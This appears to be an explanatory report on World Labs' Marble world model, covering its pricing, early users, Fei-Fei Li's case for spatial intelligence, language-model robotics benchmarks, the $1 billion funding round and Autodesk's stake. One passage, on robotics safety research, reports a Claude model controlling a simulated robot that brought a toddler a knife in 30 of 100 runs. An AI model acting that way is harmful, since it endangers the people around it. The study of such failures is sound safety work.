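API credits are separate from Marble subscriptions and cost $1 per 1,250. At mid-2026 prices, a world generated from a text prompt costs 80 credits for the panorama and 1,500 for the 3D step. One hundred worlds therefore cost 158,000 credits, or $126.40, and would take a little over eight hours to generate one after another.

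Drafts are much cheaper, at $18.40 for 100. The studio could start with those, pick the best 20, and send their panoramas back for the full version. Because Marble skips the first step when it gets a panorama, the 20 full worlds would cost $24, and the whole job $42.40.

A high-quality mesh costs $2.80, more than twice as much as the world it comes from. Meshes for all 100 worlds would add $280 and bring the total to $406.40. Splat files are free to export.

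### Who used Marble

World Labs named several early customers in its API announcement. Escape.ai turns films into 3D spaces that viewers can explore. Preview lets film-makers walk around a generated set to find camera angles and take high-resolution stills. Interior AI, Fenestra and xFigura added Marble to design tools. World Labs described these integrations but not their results, and did not say how many of the companies' users had tried them.

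Most of the other evidence comes from case studies published by World Labs. They are good evidence that people finished projects with Marble, but weaker evidence of how much time it saved, because the time estimates come from World Labs or the people it worked with.

Li said on Lenny's Podcast that World Labs had worked with Sony on its launch video, and that the technical artists and directors told her Marble had cut their production time "by 40X". The figure therefore refers to World Labs' own advertisement, not a Sony Pictures film.

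World Labs' *Bringing Marble to Life* (2025) describes the same shoot but doesn't give the figure. A team from Pixomondo, a visual effects company that Sony bought in 2022, loaded Marble's splats into Unreal Engine and showed them on a wall of LED screens behind a child actor. According to this account, modelling and texturing took days instead of the usual weeks.

The production as a whole can't have been 40 times faster. Li said the crew had only a month, and a month's work at that speed would otherwise have taken more than three years, which is too long for a marketing video. The figure could be true of a single set, if it took half a day instead of four working weeks. But World Labs published no timings, so the number isn't much use to anyone deciding whether to buy Marble.

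In a trial in Taipei, Moonshine Studio XR invited three creators to use Marble with a camera-tracking system from HTC, to find out whether people with no 3D experience could generate and film new scenes in a day. According to World Labs' *From Image to Immersive* (2025), they made more than ten environments and filmed social media clips in them the same afternoon. This is consistent with Marble's stated speed of five minutes per world, at which ten worlds take less than an hour. However, social media clips are an easy test of quality.

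For the crime series *Harlan Coben's Final Twist*, the production company Promise used Marble to recreate ten crime scenes that no longer existed, often from a few old, low-resolution photographs. Marble saved artists from starting with an empty scene, but its output was not ready to broadcast. World Labs' *From Archive to Production* (2026), published in August, describes how artists restored the photographs before Marble generated the scenes, then added missing areas, corrected inconsistencies and improved the geometry and textures. Coben then stood in front of the finished scenes on an LED stage.

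Game developers mostly built small projects with Marble. José Tijerín made a rail shooter, a game in which the player moves along a fixed path, in Unreal Engine 5 (World Labs, *Gaussian Mansion*, 2025). The genre suits Marble well because the developer can keep the camera away from the parts of a scene that look bad. Daniel Skaale used the beta to make a virtual reality game in Unity (World Labs, *Splat World*, 2025). Matt Cool said he could go from an image to a prototype with avatars and working physics in under an hour, using HTC's VIVERSE platform for the features Marble lacks.

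The evidence that Marble helps architects is mostly prediction. SHoP Architects told World Labs that the technology "will drastically reduce the communication gap" between designers and clients. That is reasonable to expect in early conversations, where a client mainly wants to know what a room might feel like and an invented detail such as a lamp does no harm. Marble doesn't provide the exact dimensions that construction drawings need.

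Psychologists were unexpected users. Li said a research team had approached World Labs to study how psychiatric patients respond to different surroundings, such as messy and tidy rooms, because such scenes normally take too long and cost too much to build. *Marble Labs*, World Labs' collection of case studies, also includes a project by researchers at the Champalimaud Foundation and King's College London on exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A static room with some invented details may be enough for this work.

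DreamLab, a British studio of about 50 people, had used Marble since the closed beta in October 2025, according to *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book on AI in the creative industries. Woodbridge, who runs the studio, describes himself as neither an evangelist nor a sceptic, and thinks Marble's release changed what counts as a creative asset.

World Labs published no user or revenue figures with either launch. By January, film-makers and game developers were clearly trying Marble, but outsiders could not tell how many were paying for it.

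## Fei-Fei Li's case that AI needs physical context

Li published her main argument for the company on 10 November 2025, two days before Marble opened to the public. On 3 February 2026 she made much the same case at the Cisco AI Summit in San Francisco. World Labs announced its $1 billion round 15 days later.

### The argument in the essay

Li, in *From Words to Worlds*, describes today's language models as "wordsmiths in the dark", which know a great deal but have no experience of the physical world. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

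1. Language records only part of the world.
2. Much of human and animal intelligence is spatial, and it came before language.
3. AI models trained on text, images and video are still bad at judging distance, size and orientation, and at predicting simple physics.
4. AI that deals with the physical world therefore needs world models, which generate 3D environments and keep them consistent.

Li uses examples from the history of science to argue that text alone can't capture some kinds of work. Eratosthenes worked out the Earth's circumference from shadows, and Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA by moving the pieces of a metal model around. Her everyday examples include parking a car, catching a set of keys and pouring coffee while half asleep. Children spend months or years learning about the world before they can talk, and animals sensed their surroundings long before any of them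 had language.

Li wrote in late 2025 that the best multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, or at "mentally" rotating an object. She added that they couldn't get through mazes or recognise shortcuts, and that AI-generated videos often lost coherence after a few seconds.

Li partly blames the way these models take in data. They cut everything into one- or two-dimensional sequences of tokens, which makes it needlessly hard to count the different chairs in a short video. A chair that appears in three frames becomes three separate groups of tokens, which the model has to match to one object. Counting would be easier for a model that stored each chair by its position in the room. She offers RTFM, which indexes its frames by camera pose, as a step in this direction.

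Li's conclusion is more modest than World Labs' later claim that simulators are the linchpin of the field. She writes that researchers haven't settled whether a model should use an explicit internal representation of geometry, but she wants it to be able to output an explicit state of the world, because many uses need one. RTFM, the example she praises, stores no 3D scene.

### Three properties of a world model

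Li defines a world model by three abilities. It should be generative, able to make worlds with consistent appearance, geometry and physics, whose current state follows from earlier ones. It should be multimodal, able to take images, video, depth maps, text, gestures or actions and fill in as complete a world as possible from partial information. It should also be interactive, able to output the next state of the world when given an action.

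Interactivity is the old definition of a world model, which Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent satisfied in 2018. Li adds that a model with a goal might one day also predict the next action. World Labs later put that ability in a separate category, the planner.

Marble met about half of this definition at launch. It accepted several kinds of input and kept its geometry mostly consistent, but its worlds were static. Li fairly called Marble "only our first step", but the ability it lacked, simulating change, is the one that matters most for robots.

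### The talk at Cisco

Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, interviewed Li. Cisco was not a neutral host, because it had announced an investment in World Labs through its venture arm the previous November (Cisco, 2025).

In Cisco's account of the session, Li called the ability to understand and navigate the real 3D world "as foundational as language intelligence". PYMNTS published the most detailed report, *Fei-Fei Li Says AI Progress Now Depends on Physical Context*. "Physical context" is the outlet's phrase, and Li's own term was still spatial intelligence.

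According to PYMNTS, Li distinguished models that make convincing pictures from models that keep a structure consistent as time passes and the viewpoint changes. Her examples of people who need that consistency were game developers, virtual production teams, architects, mental health researchers, and robotics groups that want to test a robot's actions before deploying it.

Much of Li's talk, given two weeks before World Labs announced its $1 billion round, was about why progress would be slow. Data about the physical world is scarcer and less uniform than text, so developers have to combine internet video, simulation and careful real-world recording. Li compared this to self-driving cars, which took years of data collection before even limited commercial use. Robots are harder still because they have to handle objects without breaking them, while a car moves over a constrained surface and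 has to avoid touching anything. Cisco reports that she expected general-purpose robots to take decades.

### What language leaves out

Eratosthenes is an awkward example for Li's argument. Somebody had to look at a shadow to get the angle, about 7 degrees, but the rest was arithmetic. The Earth's circumference is 360/7, or about 51, times the distance from Alexandria to Syene. A language model can do that calculation from one sentence, because text can record a measurement even though it loses most of what a scene looks like.

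Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, found something similar when they tested language models on robots for Anthropic. In one experiment they replaced the camera images with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1, which had answered questions about images better than any other model they tried. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 performed slightly worse with the descriptions, as you would expect if words leave out something a model needs. Older Claude models performed better with them, apparently because they got so little information from the images.

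The researchers also tried giving the models extra information. For a robot arm, depth maps made little difference, but a cursor helped. The model could move it around the picture to find out what was at one point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, the cursor raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. For a walking robot, the most useful aid overall was a compass that gave its heading in degrees. Li therefore seems to be right that the models lacked 3D information, but they used it best in very small pieces, such as a single distance or angle.

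Her point about animals and children is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how to build a machine. Language models learned to write good code without any physical experience, so the order in which abilities evolved may not matter much to engineers.

### Tests of spatial reasoning

The claim that current models are bad at space is the easiest part of the argument to test, and the answer changed during 2026.

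In July, Berman and colleagues reported results from eleven navigation tasks in which language models steered a simulated four-legged robot. The model received pictures from a forward-facing camera and sent commands to move or turn, while a separate network, trained in advance, handled the walking. In one task the model had to find a table marked with a large blue X. In others it had to get through a maze, or follow coloured markers to a goal and then find its way back after the markers vanished. On a scale of 0 to 100, Opus 4.6 scored about 38 to 40, depending on how much it could reason first, and Mythos Preview scored 54. A person with the same camera view and a joystick would presumably find most of these tasks easy.

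The errors on a physical robot were cruder. Grok 4.1 Fast drove it towards a glass door that was reflecting the table, and the researchers had to step in. Opus 4.6 identified a small bin as safely off to the left when it was directly ahead, and the robot caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model completed a loop of the office corridors. They usually missed a turn or lost track of which corridor the robot was in, which is close to what Li described eight months earlier.

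OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes a jump in spatial reasoning. The model could build 3D models of a house and a car's transmission, and an OpenAI employee used it with a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. In a trial reported in Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

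A larger comparison in October supports the same conclusion. RoboColiseum is a simulated test platform for robot control, and its operators connected four leading language models to it through the same control software. According to Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first of the four with 76.28%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 75.99%. All four lost to a specialised robot policy on general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, but the language models comfortably beat the specialised policies on spatial understanding.

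The language models' weakness on RoboColiseum was in handling objects, which is nearly the opposite of what Li's essay would lead one to expect. In one case a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly, and a written hint to hold it by the handles fixed the problem. Depth data still mattered somewhat. In one set of trials, removing it cut the success rate from 90% to 80%.

### Language models and a humanoid robot

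The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran a harder test in November. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), it had general-purpose language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models ran as coding agents, so they could write programs to move the robot.

There were ten household and light industrial tasks. For each, a model got five practice episodes in different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout, starting each time from a fresh copy of those files. Full success scored 100 and partial progress earned part of that. These were the top three:

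| Model | Score out of 100 | Episodes completed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. In 90 episodes of loading a dishwasher, all the models together left only five dishes in the rack. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

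In July, Berman and colleagues had not seen any model get a G1 up off the floor. The November tasks were different, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but the July results gave little reason to expect the November ones.

None of the models in this test is built to output a scene as splats or a mesh, so they are not world models in World Labs' sense. They still found their way around unfamiliar rooms and hit the right piano keys, which is good evidence that a system can act in three dimensions without first generating an explicit 3D scene. The test reveals less about how the models do this. A network may represent some geometry internally, and a coding agent can calculate positions in the programs it writes.

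Specialised robot policies offer similar evidence. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenge tasks for humanoids says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone by training on more video demonstrations. Li's worry about data still applies, because somebody has to operate the robot by hand hundreds of times to produce the demonstrations.

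### How Li could reply

Li could start with how the new models got so good at controlling robots. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, found that until October a language model's coding ability predicted its skill with robots fairly well. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 382 rating points above the prediction, a gap that multiplies the odds of beating a rival by about nine. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their models specifically on robot control, though its data can't confirm this. If so, the humanoid result is partly a success for the kind of physical training Li asked for, and less of an embarrassment to her than it looks. It would not show that the training has to involve explicit 3D.

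She could also point out that the success is mostly in simulation. Playground found that the top language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark with real robots, at about 30 minutes and $115 in model use per completed task.

There is also evidence that a model can respond well to a situation described in words and still misunderstand it in a physical setting. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models the same everyday situations as written hypotheticals and as tasks with a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. With the robot they often misread their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the gap between the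 written and robot results illustrates Li's point.

Her best reply is probably that the test itself needs a 3D world. A simulator needs explicit shapes to work out whether a hand has touched a plate, so somebody has to build that world even if the robot's controller never stores one. Language models may take over some of this work. Huxiu describes an experiment in which Lingxiao Guo gave GPT-6 Astra camera footage and movement data from a real robot, and the model rebuilt the scene in a physics simulator. But there is demand for such worlds. Artificial Analysis used 150 different scenes, 15 for each of its ten tasks. Generating 150 rooms with Marble would cost about $190 at mid-2026 API prices, and someone would still have to add the dishes, the kettle and a washing machine with a door that opens.

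## The $1 billion round and its investors

World Labs announced on 18 February 2026 that it had raised $1 billion, more than four times the $230 million it had announced in 2024. *World Labs Announces New Funding* (World Labs, 2026) lists six investors, "among others": the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia, the design software company Autodesk, the fund manager Fidelity Management & Research, Emerson Collective, and Sea, a Singapore company with a large games business.

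In an announcement a few sentences long, World Labs said it would use the money to build world models for "storytelling, creativity, robotics, scientific discovery, and beyond". It did not give a valuation, the terms or the amount each investor paid. Autodesk disclosed that it invested $200 million, according to Reuters, so the other $800 million came from at least five other investors. AMD's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), confirmed in April that it had represented AMD in the round but did not disclose how much AMD invested.

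The company's job adverts were a little more specific. SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026) found one for an engineer to work on simultaneous localisation and mapping, which robots use to map an unfamiliar place while tracking their own position, and another for a specialist in 3D reconstruction. The outlet concluded that World Labs planned to do more in robotics.

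It is unclear whether Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led the 2024 funding, took part again. The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"* lists the firm among the backers, citing the company's blog post, but the firm isn't one of the six investors named in that post. It could be one of the unnamed "others". World Labs' *About Us* page lists it among 20 backers, along with Samsung and the Singaporean state investor Temasek, but that list covers the company's whole history and doesn't give dates.

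### The reported $5 billion valuation

Four weeks before the announcement, Bloomberg reported that World Labs was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $5 billion. According to SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs reportedly raising funding at $5B valuation* (2026), Bloomberg's sources put the amount at up to $500 million and warned that the terms could still change. World Labs went on to raise $1 billion, twice that amount. The valuation may also have changed, and the company did not confirm it in the announcement.

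Even if $5 billion was the final valuation, the share of the company sold in the round depends on whether that figure includes the new $1 billion. If it does, making it a post-money valuation, the new shares made up 20% of the company. If it doesn't, the company was worth $6 billion after the round and the new shares made up about 17%.

Either way, the company's valuation had risen about fourfold or more since 2024, when the Financial Times' unnamed sources valued it at just over $1 billion. The World API's first customers can't explain much of the increase, though SiliconANGLE suggested they might explain part of it, because the API had been open for only a day when Bloomberg published its report. Marble had been on sale for ten weeks, and World Labs had released no revenue figures. Investors in 2026 were still mainly backing the research, though they could now try a product.

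### What the investors stood to gain

Fidelity, which sells nothing that World Labs needs, has the simplest motive. It manages other people's savings and makes money for them if the shares rise before World Labs goes public or someone buys it.

Autodesk, AMD and Nvidia were strategic investors, meaning they invested partly to help their own products or sales. Autodesk wanted to work with World Labs on models for its design tools. AMD and Nvidia wanted to sell World Labs chips, and each also had its own further reason to invest.

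Sea probably belongs in this group too. Its games arm, Garena, publishes the mobile shooter *Free Fire* and keeps adding maps and events to it, so it could use a fast way to make 3D environments. But *Free Fire* is popular on cheap phones, which would struggle to draw a Marble scene with 2 million splats. Marble would be more useful to Garena for trying out ideas, or for making meshes that its artists could clean up.

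Emerson Collective's motive for investing is the hardest to infer. Laurene Powell Jobs founded it, and it combines investment with philanthropy in areas such as education and the environment. It may have wanted a financial return, or liked the uses of world models in science and health that Li often talks about, or both.

A venture firm that already owns shares has a different reason to invest again, which is to keep its percentage of the company from shrinking. If a firm held 10% of World Labs before the round, and the new shares made up 20% of the company afterwards, its holding would fall to 8%. To get back to 10%, it would have to buy a tenth of the new shares, for $100 million. Existing shareholders often do this with companies they expect to do well.

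Existing shareholders also tend to know more about a company than newcomers do. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz began spending part of his time at World Labs' offices in 2024, according to his and Wang's post about the firm's first investment. But existing shareholders benefit from a high price because it raises the value of the shares they already hold, so a price that newcomers agree to pay is better evidence of what a company is worth. Of the six investors World Labs named in February, only AMD and Nvidia were among its known backers from 2024.

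### AMD, from shareholder to partner

AMD's venture arm first bought shares in World Labs in 2024, in the company's second main funding round (Series B). According to *World Labs is Joining AMD* (World Labs, 2026), the companies' technical partnership began in 2025 with work to make models train and run efficiently on AMD's graphics chips (GPUs).

The first detailed public account of this work came on 5 January 2026, when Li joined AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, on stage at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. Most of Li's segment was a demonstration of Marble, according to Rev's transcript, *AMD at CES 2026*. Her team had photographed AMD's Silicon Valley office with ordinary phones, turned the pictures into a 3D scene and redecorated it in several styles.

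Li then described moving a World Labs real-time frame model to AMD hardware. The model was presumably RTFM, whose public demo had run on an Nvidia H100, or a close relative. Li said the model was running on AMD's MI325X chip in under a week. Over the next few weeks, engineers made it more than four times faster.

The first result is more telling. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software, and the work of switching is one of the main reasons they stay. AMD's alternative to CUDA is ROCm. If a small company can get an unusual model running on it within a week, switching may be easier than many developers fear.

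The fourfold speed-up is harder to interpret. Li was comparing the model with its first version on AMD's chip, and the first version of a program on new hardware is usually slow. She gave no frame rate and no comparison with the H100, so a customer choosing between AMD's and Nvidia's chips learned little from the figure. She was also speaking at the keynote of AMD, a World Labs shareholder, 17 days before Bloomberg reported that World Labs was raising money.

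Li told Su that spatial intelligence needs "enormous memory, massive parallelism and very fast inference" (inference means running a trained model). RTFM, for example, needs memory for all the earlier frames it retrieves. The MI455X, which Su had unveiled earlier that evening, has 432 gigabytes of memory. Li said she looked forward to training larger world models on such chips and running them fast enough to react instantly.

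On 19 March, a month after the round, AMD explained why it had invested again in a post titled *Investing in World Labs* (2026). The post praises Li's team and predicts that world models will lead from creative work to simulation, and then to robots that learn in simulation. It also says that World Labs was expanding its computing on AMD's Instinct GPUs, and that AMD would help with model tuning and sales, "alongside our cloud partners". AMD agreed to buy the whole company six months later.

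### Nvidia's interest in Marble

Nvidia sells chips too, and it makes the software that many engineers use to simulate robots. Its simulator, Isaac Sim, handles the physics and the robot, but someone still has to build the virtual kitchen or warehouse around the robot. Marble can do much of that work.

Nvidia published a tutorial on this in December 2025, two months before the round. It starts with a ready-made Marble kitchen, downloaded as splats and as a collider mesh. A script converts the splats into the file format that Isaac Sim reads. The user then lines up the kitchen with a flat floor and corrects its size, which in the example meant making it about twice as big. Splats have no solid surface, so the user also imports the collider mesh, lines it up with the splats and makes it invisible. The user can then drive a wheeled robot around the kitchen, and it will bump into the counters.

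Nvidia says the process takes hours, while building such a scene by hand often took weeks. That comparison slightly overstates the time saved, because the tutorial's kitchen already existed and nothing in it opens or moves. In a World Labs case study of a robot arm stacking bins, Marble produced the warehouse, but someone added the robot, the conveyor belt and the boxes by hand in Isaac Sim as separate models.

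Marble complements Nvidia's own products because more and cheaper scenes make Nvidia's simulator and hardware more useful. The conversion script in the tutorial runs only on a computer with an Nvidia GPU, so each robotics team that adopts this method needs both the simulator and the hardware.

Nvidia was also a competitor, since it develops its own world models, called Cosmos. The tutorial recommends Lyra, an Nvidia research project that generates 3D scenes, as another source of environments. A few days before the World Labs round, Nvidia and AMD had both invested in Runway, another developer of world models. The two chipmakers seem to have cared less about predicting which developer would succeed than about ensuring that it would use their chips.

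### What World Labs bought

World Labs has disclosed little about its spending on computing. In October 2024, it chose Google Cloud as its main provider. TechCrunch reported in *Fei-Fei Li picks Google Cloud, where she led AI* (2024) that the deal could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that World Labs planned to spend a large part of its funding on renting GPU servers. The company had raised only $230 million at the time, so a deal of that size would have depended on raising more.

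Google offered World Labs a choice between Nvidia's GPUs and its own AI chips, called TPUs, and World Labs chose GPUs. James Lee, who ran Google Cloud's work with start-ups, said GPUs made more sense at that stage and that the choice might not be permanent. He would not say how many chips were involved. Google expected to get most of World Labs' business, but the contract was not exclusive, so World Labs was free to work with AMD too.

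World Labs had therefore rented Nvidia GPUs through Google, and by March 2026 it was increasing its use of AMD's. None of the companies gave the number of chips or the price in these announcements, and World Labs did not say how much of the $1 billion it would spend on computing.

### When suppliers finance their customers

By the time of the round, many people worried about chipmakers investing in companies that buy their chips. Smith (2025) observed in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that almost everyone who warned of an AI bust brought up such deals. The best-known example was Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which in turn committed to filling data centres with millions of Nvidia chips.

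If a chipmaker buys $100 million of shares in a start-up, and the start-up spends $60 million of that on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $60 million in sales. It doesn't count the $100 million as a cost, because it received shares in exchange. In the sales figures, the start-up's order looks the same as one from a company spending its own profits. No harm is done if the start-up later finds enough paying customers, but if it fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a customer at the same time, and any factories or data centres built to meet that demand are too big.

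Baker (2026) argues in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* that Nvidia was largely paying for purchases of its own chips, through shares, loans and loan guarantees. Writing in November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, Baker expected demand for the chips to fall sharply under a successor less willing to make such deals. Franzen (2026) asked in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns* how much of the AI boom had depended on investors' faith in Huang as a dealmaker.

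Baker also describes an indirect effect, using Amazon's and Alphabet's investments in Anthropic as the example. When a large, established company invests, others become more willing to invest, and some of their money goes to the large company too. Nvidia's and AMD's involvement may have helped World Labs attract other investors in the same way.

Such arrangements are common. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) studied deals between 2021 and 2025 in which one AI company invested in another, in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. In 16% of the deals, the two companies also did business with each other, and these deals made up 46% of the total value. The 46% figure overstates how much of the money was circular, because Frost and colleagues counted the full value of a funding round if even one investor traded with the company. By that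 rule, all $1 billion of the World Labs round would count, including Autodesk's $200 million and whatever Fidelity invested.

Frost and colleagues also give the main argument in defence of these deals. Unlike an outside investor, a supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, so it may be better able to judge whether the customer deserves the money. This fits AMD quite well, since it had been working with World Labs on the start-up's models since 2025. Baker, despite his criticism, sees nothing inherently wrong with a large company investing in a promising start-up that is also a customer.

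World Labs was also too small to distort the chip market, since its entire round was 1% of the sum Nvidia had planned to invest in OpenAI. AMD's March post describes both the investment and World Labs' growing use of AMD hardware, but it mentions no obligation to buy chips. When World Labs rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider keeps part of the money.

The objection is stronger when applied to the price of the shares. If a chipmaker expects its $100 million investment to bring in an extra $20 million of profit from chip sales, it can break even on shares worth only $80 million. Fidelity, which has no chips to sell, would lose $20 million on the same shares. Strategic investors can therefore afford to pay more, so a valuation they help to set is weaker evidence of what the company is worth. Fidelity's participation is some evidence that the price made sense as a purely financial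 investment, but how much depends on the size of its stake. Fidelity, AMD and Nvidia did not disclose the sizes of their stakes.

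## Autodesk's $200 million investment

Autodesk supplied a fifth of the round. It sells computer-aided design (CAD) software, including AutoCAD for technical drawings, Revit for buildings, Fusion for manufactured parts and Maya for animation. Unlike AMD and Nvidia, it had no chips to sell to World Labs. A company spokesman told Construction Dive that the investment was the largest Autodesk had ever made in a start-up.

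### The terms

Andrew Anagnost, Autodesk's chief executive, announced the investment on 18 February, the same day as the round. Autodesk said it would advise World Labs and collaborate closely with it "at the research and model level". It aimed to exchange ideas, shape the direction of the work and strengthen its own AI in the long term. Autodesk did not promise a joint product or give any dates in the announcement.

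If World Labs' reported $5 billion valuation is right, Autodesk bought between 3.3% and 4% of the company for $200 million. AEC Magazine's *Autodesk’s $200m bet on spatial AI* pointed out that Autodesk would share influence with several other large investors that have their own technical expertise.

Anagnost's reason for investing is close to Li's argument. He argued that language models are useful, but someone designing a bridge needs AI that can reason in 3D, keep track of the design over time and let people revise it. He also presented World Labs as an alternative to the industry's focus on ever-larger models and giant data centres, although the company was raising money from two chipmakers and hoped to train larger models.

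The announcement doesn't mention customer data, which matters because labeled 3D data is so scarce. In Autodesk's *Q426 Opening Commentary*, the prepared remarks for its next results call, Anagnost said that few companies had enough real-world data to train AI for design and construction, but that Autodesk did. World Labs could gain a lot from such data, but an architecture firm might object if another company trained a model on the firm's unbuilt designs.

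The announcement also doesn't name an industry to start with. Media and entertainment would be the easiest, since film-makers and game developers were already using Marble and a film set mainly has to look right. But that business brought in only $178 million of Autodesk's $3.98 billion revenue in the six months to July 2026, according to Autodesk's *FORM 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to US regulators. Architecture, engineering, construction and building operations brought in about half, so better tools for film-makers would do little to justify a $200 million investment. Anagnost also named design, construction and manufacturing when he explained the deal on Fox, and those industries need much more than a convincing picture.

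### Changing the width of one door

Suppose an architect uses Marble to generate an office. The client likes it, but the door must be exactly 900 millimetres wide.

In a design file, a door is an object with a width, a height and a link to the wall it sits in. When an architect changes the width to 900 mm, the software resizes the opening and the frame and updates the list of doors to order. The file can also store constraints, such as "keep these two walls parallel", and a history of the steps that produced each shape.

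In a Marble world, a door is a group of splats that together look like a door, and some of those at the edge blend into the wall. In the mesh version, it is a patch of triangles. Neither version has a door object, so the architect could stretch the patch in a program such as Blender, but the wall around it wouldn't adjust and no list of doors would change.

To get a door she can edit properly, the architect would have to do something like this:

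1. Set the scale of the whole scene, using an object whose size she knows.
2. Separate the door from the wall, the handle and the shadow on the floor.
3. Fit flat surfaces to the bumpy ones in the scene.
4. Replace those surfaces with a wall of a certain thickness and a door with a frame, hinges and a direction of swing.
5. Add the rules that connect the door to the wall and the wall to the rest of the office.
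6. Set the width to 900.

The first step introduces an error. Suppose she assumes the desk is a standard 1,600 millimetres long. Splats fade out gradually, so she might locate each end only to within 10 millimetres. Her measurement could then be off by 20 millimetres, or 1.25%, which is about 11 millimetres on the door. Locating the door's edges could add another 20 millimetres, for a total error of about 31. This also assumes that Marble generated the desk and the door at the same scale.

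A more accurate model would reduce the error, but the other steps would still be necessary. If Marble generated the office from a sentence, the door has no true width. The architect decides that it is 900 millimetres wide, and she needs a file that can store that width.

Step 5 is harder because different rules can produce the same shape. A 900-millimetre door in the middle of a 4-metre wall has its left edge 1,550 millimetres from the corner. The rule could be "centre the door" or "keep the left edge 1,550 millimetres from the corner", and the office would look the same either way. If the client asks for a 5-metre wall, the first rule moves the edge to 2,050 millimetres and the second leaves it where it was. Even a perfect scan of the original office can't show which rule the architect wanted. Engineers call this missing information design intent.

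She would probably draw the wall and door from scratch and use the Marble scene as a visual reference. Architects often work in a similar way from laser scans of existing buildings. For one office, this is easier than converting the scene, but she still has to do all the drawing herself.

Even a perfect conversion would leave out information that a building project needs. Anagnost argued on the results call that the correct answer in a live project also depends on regulations, permissions and approvals, and that people must be able to trace and reverse each decision. The argument suits Autodesk, which sells the software that keeps those records, but it is a fair description of construction, where the contractor who orders a door needs to know that someone approved its width.

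### Neural CAD

In September 2025, five months before the World Labs round, Autodesk had announced its own generative models, called neural CAD, which produce CAD geometry directly. Autodesk's *The evolution of creative expression* (2025) describes them as the first of several kinds of AI model it was developing for design and manufacturing. In *Reimagine CAD with Autodesk's New AI Tech* (2025), Mike Haley, who runs the company's research, said they would arrive in 2026 in Fusion and in Forma, Autodesk's software for planning buildings.

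One model, neural CAD for geometry, generates a precise shape from a text prompt and spatial constraints. Autodesk says it can also generate the sequence of commands a person would use to make the shape in ordinary CAD software.

The commands make the shape easy to change. Two commands might produce a door panel by drawing a rectangle 900 by 2,100 millimetres and extending it to a thickness of 40 millimetres. To make the panel wider, the engineer changes the 900 and the software repeats both steps. A mesh of the same panel has eight corners and twelve triangles, and its width is only the distance between corners. Architosh (2025) likewise identifies editing as the difference between neural CAD and the 3D graphics that systems such as ChatGPT could produce at the time, since designers can adjust neural CAD's results with the usual CAD controls.

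A second model, neural CAD for buildings, helps architects move between an early concept and more detailed layouts and building systems, Cadalyst reports. For example, an architect could sketch the rough form of an office block and have the model propose the floor plans.

Autodesk trained its neural CAD models on professional design data, according to AEC Magazine's *Autodesk unleashes neural CAD*. The article also quotes the company's prediction, made before the models went on sale, that they will automate "80 to 90%" of what designers typically do. In its article on the World Labs deal, AEC Magazine described Autodesk's work on neural CAD and other AI features as narrow in scope so far.

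The evidence is better for Sketch AutoConstrain, a smaller AI feature in Fusion that suggests the constraints an engineer probably intended in a drawing. This is a simple version of step 5 in the door example. On the results call, Autodesk said the feature had supplied more than 3.8 million constraints since its launch in 2025, up from 2.6 million a quarter earlier. Commercial users accepted almost two thirds of its suggestions. That rate is good for a tool whose suggestions an engineer checks one at a time. But software that converted a whole generated office without supervision would probably get many of the rules wrong, given that users still reject more than a third of suggestions on flat sketches.

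In June 2026 Haley published a paper on neural CAD. According to GamesBeat's *Autodesk’s Neural CAD brings AI reasoning to design and engineering*, the paper argues that a language model can describe a product and an image model can draw one, but neither inherently understands the geometry of a CAD model or the intent behind it. Autodesk's *The next stage in 3D design is here* states that such models cannot reason about the 3D world with the accuracy and precision designers need.

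Part of that claim now looks wrong, given the 3D models that GPT-6 Astra could build three months after Haley's paper. A language model that writes good code can also write CAD commands, so general-purpose AI may come to compete with neural CAD as well as with World Labs. An engineer would still have to check that the parts fit and that the design is easy to revise.

### How the two approaches could meet

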